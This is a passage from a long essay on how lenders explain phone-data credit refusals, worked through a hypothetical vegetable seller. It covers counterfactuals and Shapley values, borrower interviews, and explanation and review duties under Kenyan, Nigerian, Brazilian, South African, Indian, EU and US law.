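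But the last column of the table contains four such sentences, and there are many more if the seller changes several things at once. A battery average of 60%, five more outgoing calls and five fewer calls with unknown numbers also add up to 40 points. The usual answer is to look for the smallest change. In symbols, the lender searches for values x′ that reach the cut-off while keeping the distance from the applicant's own values x as small as possible:

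distance = Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ÷ sⱼ

The divisor sⱼ is how much feature j typically varies between people, and it is needed because ten points of battery and ten days of mobile money are not comparable amounts. Without it, the smallest number in the column is the ten extra days of mobile money. But if applicants typically differ by 15 points of battery, 15 outgoing calls, three calls with unknown numbers and four days of mobile money, the distances are 2.7 for the battery, 1.3 for outgoing calls, 4.7 for calls with unknown numbers and 2.5 for mobile money, and the lender will advise the seller to make 20 more outgoing calls a week.

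This advice is strange because outgoing calls lowered the seller's score less than either of the other two weak features did. The attribution is based on how the seller differs from the average applicant, while the counterfactual is the smallest change that would bring the score to 600. That change depends on the points per unit of each feature and on how the size of a change is measured. Even a feature listed as a strength in the attribution can offer a route to approval, as the mobile-money days do.

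To raise the battery average to 85%, the seller could buy a power bank, which costs money and does nothing for the ability to repay. Making 20 more calls a week would mean buying more airtime. Taking only one call a week from an unknown number would mean turning away new customers, so the seller would earn less and be a riskier borrower despite the better score. Keeping more than KES 500 in the account every day of the month is the only one of the four changes clearly related to repayment, and it is probably the hardest for somebody living from day to day.

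The wording of the explanation also affects how the seller responds. If the lender writes "calls with strangers", the seller may stop answering the phone. If it writes "calls with numbers not saved in your contacts", which is what the app counts, the seller can save customers' numbers and keep taking their calls. That would raise the score without making the seller more likely to repay, so the lender may not want to be so precise.

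The lender can easily exclude impossible changes, such as becoming older, from its advice. Excluding pointless changes is harder because it requires knowing which features affect repayment and which are only correlated with it, and a model fitted to past outcomes does not contain that information. The counterfactual correctly describes what would change the score, but the lender has usually not studied whether having a power bank would make a seller more likely to repay.

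The lender's advice can also go out of date. By the time the seller has built up a month of full batteries, the lender may have refitted the model or raised the cut-off to 610, and the seller may be refused again despite doing exactly what the lender suggested. A lender could avoid this by honoring its advice for a fixed period. Without such a promise, a counterfactual describes only the past application, though the applicant will naturally read it as an offer.

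### When features interact

All of this assumed that the model adds up points. Models made of many decision trees don't, because the effect of one feature can depend on another. Suppose the lender changes one rule so that a call with an unknown number takes off three points if the applicant's battery averages under 50%, and one point otherwise. The seller still gets 560, but a person with average values now gets 619, a gap of 59 points. Outgoing calls and mobile money account for −10 and +8 as before, which leaves −57 for the battery and the calls with unknown numbers together. How much of the −57 is due to each?

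The most common answer uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Start from the average applicant and switch the features to the seller's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. Since the size of a step depends on the order, do this in every possible order and take the average. The calculation needs the points from these two features in four cases:

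| Average battery level | Calls a week with unknown numbers | Points from both together |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 8 | 57 |
| 45% | 8 | 21 |
| 65% | 15 | 50 |
| 45% | 15 | 0 |

If the battery goes first, it accounts for −36 (from 57 to 21) and the calls for −21. If the calls go first, they account for −7 (from 57 to 50) and the battery for −50. The averages are −43 for the battery and −14 for the calls, which add up to −57 as they should. For any number n of features, the general formula for feature i is

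φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Four features give 16 sets to score and 20 give more than a million, so software relies on shortcuts and sampling. The best-known software method, SHAP, dates from a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee.

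Shapley values always add up to the gap between the two scores, and two features that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares. But a borrower could easily misread them. Because calls with unknown numbers have an attribution of −14, the seller might expect to gain 14 points by cutting them to the average of eight, but the actual gain is 21. Raising the battery level to the average of 65% gains 50 points, although its attribution is −43. The figures differ because each Shapley value averages over situations the seller is not in, including that of a person with the average battery level and the seller's calls.

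The seller also could not guess from these numbers the easiest way to qualify. Under the changed rule, raising the battery average from 49% to 50% adds 31 points, and 55% is enough to get the loan. An attribution of −43 does not show that a threshold is so close.

The method can also require scores for people who could not exist. If the lender adds the average mobile-money balance as a feature, the calculation may include someone with an average balance of KES 50 and more than KES 500 in the account on all 30 days. No past borrower looked like that, so the model's score is arbitrary, but the method still averages it with the others.

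Finally, attributions from SHAP and similar methods can vary materially after small changes to the data or the sampling procedure. Kanziga and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2020 showing this, and they consider it a particular worry for refusal notices. In their own model they use SHAP only on the part that the scorecard can't explain, and their procedure repeats the analysis on 500 resampled versions of the test data to check whether the ranking of features holds. They treat instability as a warning about the individual explanation. That seems sensible, but an applicant whose explanation carries the warning has no dependable account of the refusal.

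### Whether an explanation can reveal a wrong decision

According to SmarterArticles, three researchers in Germany showed in 2026 that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, reveal whether a decision about a person was wrong. Put so generally, it sounds too strong, since somebody who learns that the lender recorded the wrong income has plainly learned of an error. But there is a simple argument for a version of the claim:

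1. An attribution depends only on the model, the applicant's feature values and the reference.
2. Two applicants can have the same feature values although one would repay and the other would not.
3. These two applicants receive the same attribution.
4. So the attribution cannot show which of them the lender was wrong to refuse.

The same holds for counterfactuals, which also depend only on the model, the applicant's values and the chosen measure of distance. This matters in practice because so many refusals are mistaken in this sense. If a phone model had accepted only half of the borrowers in Björkegren and Grissen's South American data, about five in six of those it refused would have been people who did repay. A lender could have sent each of them a detailed and accurate attribution even though the refusal was mistaken.

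An explanation gives a person something to check against what they already know. An applicant who learns that the lender recorded an income of zero can produce a payslip, and one who learns that a higher income lowered the score can see that something is odd. Applicants have little such knowledge about incidental signals. Few people would find it odder that a low battery added 20 points to their score than that it subtracted 20, because they have no expectation either way. A programming error that reversed the sign of the battery feature would therefore look as plausible to the applicant as the correct version.

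Lenders could help by reporting how reliable the decision is as well as how it was made. The seller might learn, for instance, what share of past borrowers with a score near 560 repaid, if the lender has made any loans at that level. This would not show that the refusal was wrong either, but the seller would at least know that the lender had relied on a probability and had not found anything out about the seller.

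### Models that read the transactions themselves

The methods so far start from features that somebody has condensed from the records. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) gives the example of 12 months of account activity condensed into average income, how much that income fluctuates, regular commitments, the frequency of overdrafts and the usual month-end balance. An applicant could recognize all of these.

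Some lenders now skip much of this step. Affirm, an American company that lets shoppers pay in installments, uses a transformer at US checkouts, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026). A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, turns each item in a sequence into a list of numbers, then repeatedly adjusts every list based on the others, using weights it learned in training. Affirm's model learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history as well as from summary measures. It has approved eligible people whom the company's earlier models declined, including some with no FICO score, so people with little credit history stand to gain.

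Affirm's events come from credit histories, an ordinary basis for lending. But a lender in Kenya could train the same kind of network on the M-Pesa messages in applicants' inboxes, and each of the three kinds of explanation would then have problems.

To write a reason notice, a lender has to name the factors behind the refusal, but a network that reads raw transactions has no named factors. Somebody has to invent categories afterward, such as airtime, rent and betting, and assign the transactions' effects on the decision to them. These categories may not match any pattern the network relies on.

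An attribution would have to cover individual events. With 600 transactions, the seller might learn that a payment of KES 250 on June 3 lowered the score by a fifth of a point. The seller would recognize that payment, whereas most people would not recognize their average battery level. But the score may have fallen because of the six days without transactions that followed, and a list of events would not show that gap. It is also unclear what each payment should be compared with. There is no average transaction to substitute for the real one, and deleting a payment leaves a record in which the balances no longer add up.

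Counterfactuals about the past don't help either, since an applicant who received money on the ninth of the month can't go back and receive it on the third. The search for a counterfactual might also produce a history that fits no real person. A good alternative is for the lender to let applicants ask about the future. It could add three months of invented transactions to the seller's real ones, such as KES 1,000 saved every Monday, and run the model again. The result would be a forecast that depends on the model staying the same, but it would concern something the seller could do.

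A lender might also train a simple scorecard to imitate the network and then explain the scorecard. The explanations would be clear, but they would describe a model that did not make the decision. The scorecard may match the network closely for most people, but a small discrepancy can change the outcome for applicants near the cut-off, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

Sequence models also blur the line between ordinary and incidental data. A developer who feeds in complete messages has not chosen to use the hour at which somebody buys airtime, but the hour is in the data and the network can use it. The lender could then truthfully say that it never selected that feature. To find out whether the hour affects the scores, somebody would have to change the times in many records, keep everything else the same, and see whether the scores change. Until the lender runs a test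 like that, its own staff don't know what the refusal was based on, so they can't tell the borrower the reason, let alone help the borrower understand it.

### What borrowers make of a refusal

The most detailed evidence from borrowers comes from India. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 29 low- and middle-income users of instant-loan apps, mainly in Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. All had lost a good deal of income during the pandemic. The interviews, held by video and phone in English, Kannada, Tamil and Hindi, averaged 55 minutes. The researchers chose participants partly by whether the apps had approved them, so some had been refused loans.

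Borrowers who got no explanation made up their own, usually blaming themselves. One who was sure of being creditworthy thought, "Maybe I made some mistake while typing." Others felt ashamed and were less likely to talk to friends or ask for help. Some gave up on such apps altogether, and one said, "I felt that this gate had closed for me." This suggests that not telling borrowers why they were refused does some harm beyond the refusal itself. A borrower who blames a typing error has no reason to complain and may just type more carefully next time.

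Participants' theories of how the apps decided were often reasonable guesses. One woman borrowed through her husband's phone because she suspected that salaries and credit cards affected the limit. Another participant praised an app for not considering caste, religion or skin color, and said of the lenders, "They simply believe us based on what we type." The privacy policies of popular apps listed much more than what borrowers typed, including the phone's model, memory and storage, the network operator and texts from financial senders. The same participant had talked about lightening a face in photographs to get past the app's checks, so even one person could describe the technology as both ignoring skin color and biased by it.

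These people did not describe the banks as any clearer. They complained that bank staff sent them away with talk of a server problem, and one said of the banks, "There are a lot of internal things that we don't understand." Many were grateful to the apps, and several were eager to say so in the interviews. The study is limited as evidence about explanations because the researchers recruited partly through an agency, spoke to few people, and did not test whether a better explanation would have changed anyone's mind.

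The Center for Financial Inclusion found a similar pattern in Rwanda, on a similar scale. Of 30 digital borrowers, 16 had been refused a loan at some time. Ten of the 16 remembered getting an explanation, and six of those ten were dissatisfied with it. So at most four of the 16 remembered an explanation and had no complaint about it, though others may have forgotten messages they received. When asked what explanation would be acceptable, borrowers wanted more detail and more contact. A 38-year-old woman said lenders call when a payment is late and should also call when they refuse a loan.

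In Kenya, part of the difficulty is vocabulary. *Msamiati wa Teknolojia Dijitali* (Chimerah, Juma and colleagues, 2023), a lexicon of digital terms in Kiswahili, translates "algorithm" as "alogaridhimu". It defines the word as a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as finding the largest common divisor, and as the rules a computer uses to work through a mathematical puzzle. Nanjala Nyabola, who coordinated the project, told Quartz that English words had been filling the gaps, in a mixture she calls "Swanglish".

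The definition is correct but would still mislead a refused borrower. Someone who thinks a score is a set of rules will want to know which rule they broke, and there isn't one. The lender based the points in the seller's score on how other people repaid, and the general meaning of "algorithm" does not include this important fact. A lender could explain the decision in any language without using the word, by writing that it compared the applicant's phone use with that of earlier customers and that customers with similar records often failed to repay.

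Public messages about scoring in Kenya can be vaguer than this. Mwesigwa and colleagues listened to a live audio show on X in which Susan Auma Mang'eni, the senior official responsible for small businesses, presented the Hustler Fund. She said the fund builds credit scores from telephone company and bank data, and advised listeners that "your behavior is your property." Listeners could gather that their behavior counts but not which behavior, so they could not tell whether to save more, call more or charge their phones.

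Ramesh and colleagues doubt that individual explanations will be enough, because vulnerable borrowers have little power to act on what they learn and are often too ashamed to compare experiences. They propose online spaces where borrowers can do this anonymously. Such spaces would also help borrowers interpret the scorecard. The seller's attribution contains −21 for calls with unknown numbers, but the seller can't tell from this whether the deduction reflects a personal quirk or affects every trader in the market. Ten traders comparing their notices would see whether they shared it.

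Even a good explanation helps only if it concerns something the person can comment on. One of the Rwandan borrowers, a 52-year-old woman, was refused a loan because she had repaid an earlier one late while she was in the hospital. If the lender had called her, she said, "I would have explained my condition." She knew and understood the reason for the refusal, accepted that lateness was relevant, and had an answer, but had nobody to give it to.

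## What the law obliges lenders to explain and review

Many countries now require lenders to provide someone to hear a borrower's answer, as the Rwandan woman who had been in the hospital needed, and some also require them to give reasons. These duties come partly from data protection laws, which give people rights when a computer alone decides something important about them, and partly from credit laws, which require a lender to give reasons for a refusal however it reached the decision. Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil rely mostly on data protection law, and the United States on credit law. The difference matters to a refused borrower because a lender can sometimes avoid the data protection duties by having an employee approve whatever the computer decided.

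### Kenya

Kenya's main provision is section 35 of the *Data Protection Act* (2019), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or significantly affects them. A lender may still decide by computer alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person consented. A lender can nearly always point to consent in its app, or argue that it needs a decision before it can make a contract, so the right will rarely stop a lender from refusing somebody by computer alone.

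The exceptions cancel only that opening right, however. On the natural reading, a lender that relies on one of them still owes the applicant everything in the rest of the section:

1. The lender notifies the applicant in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it took the decision by automated means alone.
2. The applicant may ask the lender either to reconsider or to take a new decision that is not solely automated.
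3. The lender considers the request, including any relevant information the applicant sends, and complies with it.
4. The lender writes again to report what it did and the outcome.

The vegetable seller should ask for a new decision rather than a reconsideration, because a lender could "reconsider" by running the same model on the same records, and would get 560 again. The Act gives the lender "a reasonable period" to respond but sets no number of days, which suits a mortgage better than a one-month loan. It also lets the applicant make the request "after a reasonable period of receipt" of the notice, which, taken literally, would oblige people to wait before they complain. This seems to be a drafting error, and the drafters presumably meant "within".

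Section 35 does not require the lender to give a reason. The lender could comply in full by writing to tell the seller only that a computer had refused the loan. The duty to explain comes from regulation 22 of Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), which requires a lender that decides by automated means to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences. The lender must also make sure that the person can obtain human intervention and express a point of view. But the regulation leaves open whether the lender must explain the particular refusal or only how its scoring works in general, so a lender might try to comply with a paragraph in its privacy policy.

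The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, is more definite. Lenders that score credit with AI must explain the main scoring factors on request and let applicants contest the decision before a person with authority to reverse it. In one of the note's examples, a qualified reviewer examines an insurance claim afresh. The Office also treats scores and predictions about a person as that person's data, so the seller could ask to see the score of 560 as well as the recorded battery average of 45%. Under the regulations, the lender has seven days to answer an access request, free of charge, and 14 days to correct a record it accepts is wrong.

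The note is guidance, not legislation, but lenders have good reason to follow it. The Office investigates complaints, and it names failure to explain a decision on request as a ground for one. The note does slightly overstate its legal basis, because it lists an explanation of the logic among the protections in the Act, although the duty to explain appears in the regulations. A lender could also argue in court that "principal factors" goes further than "meaningful information about the logic", but the argument would be weak, since it is hard to see how anyone could give meaningful information about a score without mentioning what mainly determined it.

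What it doesn't do is put the reasons in the refusal itself. The applicant has to ask, and somebody who blames a typing error for the refusal, as one Indian borrower did, is unlikely to. The privacy notice must list the categories of data that the lender uses, but the note's own example of a digital lender uses the category "device usage patterns". Few people who read that would think of their battery. (In another example, the Office would confine a lender to financial and transactional information, which sits awkwardly with this one.)

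### Nigeria, Brazil, South Africa and India

Section 37 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) contains the same right with the same three exceptions. It adds rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. OAL, a Nigerian law firm, reads these added rights as applying even when one of the exceptions does. This must be right, because safeguards that covered only decisions the law already forbids would have little point.

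Nigerian lenders must give notice before they collect a person's data. They must disclose that they make automated decisions, what those decisions may mean for the person, and that the person may object to and challenge them. The Act does not require another notice when the computer refuses someone. These sections also do not mention the "logic involved", a phrase that appears in both Kenya's regulations and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A Nigerian lender could tell the seller that a computer would score the application and that a low score might mean refusal, and stay within the Act without naming any feature. The seller could demand a copy of the data and find the 45% in it, but the copy need not show that the figure lowered the score.

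The regulator has filled part of this gap. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *NDP Act GAID 2025* (2025), a directive on how to apply the Act, took effect on September 19, 2025, according to Anigbogu's *From principles to practice*. The Commission may audit a firm on whether it discloses the risks of its technology and what the technology can do, in particular its use of algorithms for profiling. A schedule defines "transparent" as disclosing all material facts that may help a person make an informed decision, and the battery rule is arguably such a fact. But both provisions concern what a firm discloses about its processing, and neither clearly requires a lender to explain why it refused a particular person.

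The directive is stronger on complaints. The Commission must acknowledge a complaint within seven days, and a firm under investigation normally has 21 days to reply. People can also serve a standard grievance notice on the firm, including by phone message, and the firm must report its decision to the Commission. A civil society organization may serve the notice in the public interest. For example, an association of market traders could use it to ask a lender about a pattern that no single trader could see.

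In June 2026 the Commission announced a review of the Act aimed at AI, robotics and big data, according to *What Kenya and Nigeria now require of AI in credit decisions*, an article by FinBox, which sells lending software. The 2023 text remains the law until the review produces an amendment.

Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 is more explicit about credit. Article 20 lets people request review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that define their credit profile. On request, the lender must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, though it may withhold commercial secrets. The law no longer requires a person to carry out the review. The original text did, and the president vetoed Congress's 2019 attempt to restore the requirement. A Brazilian lender can therefore argue that a second program may review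 the first one's decision. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held in 2014 that lenders may score people without their consent, but that people can ask which personal data went into the score and where those data came from.

Under section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, a lender can use the contract exception if it granted the person's request. If it refused, it can use the exception only if it took appropriate measures to protect the person, which means letting them make representations and giving them enough information about the underlying logic to do so. This distinction is sensible because people who got what they asked for have little need for such protection.

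South Africa also has a credit law that applies whether or not a decision is automated. Under section 62 of the National Credit Act, a consumer who asks must be told in writing the "dominant reason" for a refusal, or for a lower limit on a credit facility than they applied for. Kenyan law has no clear equivalent for borrowers who get a much smaller loan than they asked for. Zambia's *Credit Reporting Act* and Botswana's *Credit Information* statute also provide for notice of adverse action and a right to challenge information. Both are built around credit bureau records, so they may do little for thin-file borrowers who are refused because of records from their own phones.

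Indian law offers the least to a refused app borrower. The Reserve Bank of India's fair practices code requires banks to give the main reasons for rejecting a loan application in writing, but its code for nonbank finance companies, which back many app loans, contains no such duty. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people a right to a summary of their data and to corrections, but not to an explanation or human review of an automated decision. Those rights are not yet fully in effect, because the rules issued in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to comply. A borrower can still complain about a refusal, since the Reserve Bank's 2025 directions on digital lending require a grievance officer, and a complaint that goes unresolved for 30 days can be taken to an ombudsman.

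### Two European rulings and two newer laws

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on what counts as a decision and what counts as an explanation. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit bureau involved, concerned the first question. SCHUFA scores how likely a person is to meet payment commitments, and banks use the score. SCHUFA could claim that it only supplied a number, while the bank could claim that a person there made the decision after seeing it. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, would then have applied to neither.

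The court warned, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, of a "risk of circumventing Article 22" if the score counted only as a preparatory act. It held that producing the score is an automated decision when the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it, in the law firm Michalsons' wording, to make, carry out or end a contract. It then sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed such scoring.

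The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, decided on February 27, 2025, concerned the explanation of an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the court called CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her, however, showed very good credit standing.

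An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that Dun & Bradstreet give CK the personal data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed that Dun & Bradstreet provide scores computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

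The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. The court added that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have altered the result. With this kind of counterfactual explanation, a lender could tell the seller about the 20 extra outgoing calls and never mention the battery. However, the duty to make clear which data it used should require the lender to disclose that it used the battery data.

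According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, which is a higher standard than accuracy.

These rulings bind only courts in the European Union. Kenya's section 35 and Nigeria's section 37 follow the GDPR closely enough that regulators and judges in those countries may draw on the rulings, but they don't have to.

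Two newer European laws also cover decisions that are not "solely automated." The consumer credit directive (2023/2225) applies from November 20, 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer can demand human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to express a view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses someone must also tell them, without delay, that it used automated processing and how they can contest the result. Unlike its predecessor, the directive covers loans below 200 euros, so it applies to loans as small as those Kenyan apps make.

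The EU's AI Act gives a person a right to an explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if the system did not decide alone. But an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027, so until then a European borrower should look to the GDPR and the directive.

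### The American duty to give reasons

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. This duty applies to every kind of lender and every method of decision, including a loan officer's judgment. A lender can't give as its only reason that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so "Your score was 560 and we require 600" would not be enough.

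The official commentary on the regulation covers scoring systems, and parts of it fit battery levels well. The reasons a lender gives must relate to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the actual reason even when the applicant may not see how the factor relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.

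The same commentary weakens the notice in two ways. It lets the lender choose how to select the main reasons, for example by comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who barely passed. It also does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender may list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. That omission does little harm for residence, but an applicant told only that the factor was battery charge could not guess whether the battery was too full or too empty.

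The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, issued two circulars on how they apply to complex models. In 2022 it stated that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying its algorithm is too complicated to explain. In 2023 it added that lenders may not choose the closest item on the sample list of reasons if that item does not reflect the actual reason. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too general. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, including 67 documents in May 2025. But the circulars only interpreted the regulation, which lenders must still follow even if the circulars are withdrawn.

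States can enforce similar standards. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its automated underwriting. The state alleged that Earnest's refusal notices were inaccurate and its models were biased.

### When a person approves what the computer decided

The data protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender might employ a clerk who sees the seller's score of 560 and the cut-off of 600 and presses a button marked "decline". If that makes the decision human, the seller loses the Kenyan notice, the explanation of principal factors and the right to a new decision. A lender could then reduce what it owes applicants by adding a meaningless human step.

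In Kenya, Regulation 22 covers decisions made "without any human involvement", which may exclude the clerk's decision because the clerk is involved in some sense. The Office's guidance covers decisions without *meaningful* human involvement, which would include it. If a lender contested this, a court should probably side with the Office. Section 35 of the Act covers decisions based solely on automated processing. That still describes the decision if the clerk would have pressed the button whatever the applicant's circumstances, and regulations made under the Act should not remove protection that the Act gives.

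Software vendors have noticed the opening. FinBox, whose product Sentinel AI runs credit decisions, says that "[k]eeping a human on the decision is the way through." It describes a rule engine that "holds the decision" while AI agents gather information and make recommendations. But a rule engine is also automated processing, and none of the African provisions distinguishes between AI and fixed rules, so a lender cannot avoid them by replacing a neural network with the seller's five lines of arithmetic. FinBox also describes sending results to a person for review. Whether that meets the law depends on what the person does.

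Having somebody glance at each application costs very little. Kenya's licensed lenders had 9.6 million loans on their books in August 2026. At five minutes each, reviewing that many would take 800,000 hours, a year's work for about 400 full-time employees across 281 lenders. Lenders make more decisions than that, but even five times as many would need only 2,000 people. So the expense will not deter a lender that wants to avoid the rules this way. A proper review, in which somebody calls the applicant and looks at the records, might take an hour, and lenders could afford it only for people who ask.

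The SCHUFA ruling suggests that how closely a lender follows the score is a better test than whether a human was present. The CJEU noted that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", a finding that Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* singles out as particularly significant. A regulator could ask a lender for similar evidence, such as how often employees departed from the score in the past year and how long they spent on each file. A high rate of agreement would not prove that the review was meaningless, because a reviewer who agrees with the computer 99 times in 100 may still be useful in the remaining case. But if the reviewers had refused all 50,000 applicants below the cut-off, it would be hard to argue that they had made those decisions themselves.

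In the SCHUFA case, a separate firm supplied the score, so the ruling does not automatically settle how to treat a clerk at a lender with its own model. The reasoning still applies well there, and it is directly relevant to lenders that buy their scores. If a Kenyan court followed it, the supplier of a phone-based score could owe the borrower an explanation even if the borrower had never heard of the supplier.

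A simpler solution is to have the refusal itself trigger the duty, as American and South African credit law does, regardless of who or what made the decision. Software that can compute a score can also compute which features lowered it and text the result at almost no cost, so the usual objection, that giving reasons for every refusal would burden small lenders, has more force for a loan officer with a paper file. The more serious risk is that lenders send everyone the same stock phrases, roughly the practice the American bureau criticized in 2023.

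### Trade secrets

Lenders often argue that an explanation would give away their scoring method. Austrian law used to exclude access, as a general rule, where it would compromise a business secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that a country may not settle the matter in advance. A firm that claims secrecy must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Under Brazil's looser rules, the data protection authority may audit a lender's system for discrimination if the lender withholds information as a commercial secret. An audit could uncover bias, but it would not give the applicant an explanation.

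The European procedure is fair in principle but slow. An Austrian court first found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025, after which the case still had to return to Vienna. The dispute was over a phone contract at ten euros a month. Someone refused a KES 5,000 loan will not wait that long, so a lender can gain a good deal just by claiming secrecy.

How good the argument is depends on what the lender must reveal. Suppose the lender sends full attributions, and the seller learns that 15 calls a week with unknown numbers cost 21 points. A neighbor with 11 such calls learns that they cost nine. The two of them can work out the weight:

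(−21 − (−9)) ÷ (15 − 11) = −3 points per call

Two notices are enough to recover the weight of any feature on which the recipients differ, and a competitor could collect hundreds. A complicated model would require far more notices, but they would still reveal something about it. A lender therefore has much more reason to keep the numbers secret than the names of the features. An American notice that lists the battery and the calls without amounts would not allow this calculation, and American lenders have given such reasons for decades without any secrecy exemption from the duty to give them.

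### Notices for the vegetable seller

The table applies each of these laws to the lender's refusal of the seller, as if the seller lived in the country where that law is in force. It uses the invented scorecard as is and leaves out any limits on the data a lender may collect.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the seller can get | Must the lender name battery level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | A solely automated decision | Notice that a computer decided; principal factors on request; a new decision | Yes, if the seller asks and the lender follows the guidance |
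| Nigeria | A solely automated decision | Notice before data collection; human intervention; a chance to contest | Not clearly |
| Brazil | A solely automated decision | Criteria on request, except secrets; review, possibly by machine | Probably, unless the lender pleads secrecy |
| South Africa, credit law | Any refusal | One dominant reason, on request | Only if it ranks first |
| India, banks only | Any refusal | Main reasons in writing | Possibly |
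| European Union, GDPR | A solely automated decision, including a score that others rely on strongly | An explanation of the data used; human intervention; a chance to contest | Yes |
| European Union, credit directive | An assessment that involves automated processing | An explanation of the logic; a review | Probably |
| United States | Any refusal | Specific principal reasons | Yes |

Under South African law, the dominant reason depends on what the lender compares the seller with. If the lender uses the average applicant, the reason is the calls with unknown numbers, and if it uses the best possible values, the reason is the battery.

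An American lender could not leave the battery out of its notice so easily, because it is among the top two factors under either comparison. The notice might read "calls with numbers not in contacts, battery level, number of outgoing calls", and the lender would not have to give any figures or say whether each factor was too high or too low. A European notice should be more useful. It might list the four records the lender used and state that an average battery level of 85% would have led to approval. A Kenyan seller would first receive a message that an automated system had made the decision. Only a second message, sent on request, would mention the battery, and the seller would receive neither if the lender could present a clerk's click as a human decision.

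The seller may still not learn why a low battery counts against an applicant. American rules expressly excuse lenders from explaining this. The European rulings require a lender to give the rationale or the criteria it relied on, so it can probably give only the criteria. The Kenyan guidance requires a lender to give the principal factors, which it can do without justifying them.

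## What it takes to contest a score that rests on habits

A lender can send the vegetable seller every notice these laws require and still decline to discuss the result. Contestability means that an applicant can have a wrong refusal reviewed and changed, which a notice alone doesn't ensure. Several things that resemble contestability don't ensure it either.

The Rwandan woman who had been in the hospital got an explanation but had no way to answer it. A complaint may be about a rude agent or a slow app, and the lender can settle it with an apology. People contest a decision through an appeal, which achieves little if they have no evidence to bring or the reviewer has no power to change the decision, as when the lender merely reruns the model.

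Applying again differs from contesting in a more basic way. Researchers call the ability to get a better result next time "recourse". Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse concerns future decisions and takes for granted that the refusal was sound, while a person who contests is challenging a past decision they suspect was mistaken. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, draw the same distinction. It matters because, if the refusal was a mistake, a seller who buys a power bank, waits a month and reapplies has spent money and time making up for the lender's error.

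Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision, and hold that contestability requires only the first. That seems right for small loans. If the seller had to prove creditworthiness before anyone opened the file, no contest would ever begin. Saying "the people who call me are my customers" should be enough to start a review.

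*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) sorts systems for contesting decisions along two axes. The first runs from precise rules, such as a seven-day deadline for a reply, to open-ended standards, such as Kenya's "reasonable period." The second runs from procedure alone to procedure backed by a substantive right, and it matters more for incidental signals. A lender that owes the seller only a procedure can hear the complaint, agree that the callers are customers, and still leave the score at 560, because no norm forbids it to count customers' calls against a seller.

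### Grounds about the applicant

Someone refused on a phone-based score might argue any of the following:

1. Wrong data: the lender recorded something that did not happen.
2. Wrong person: the records are accurate but describe somebody else who used the phone or the number.
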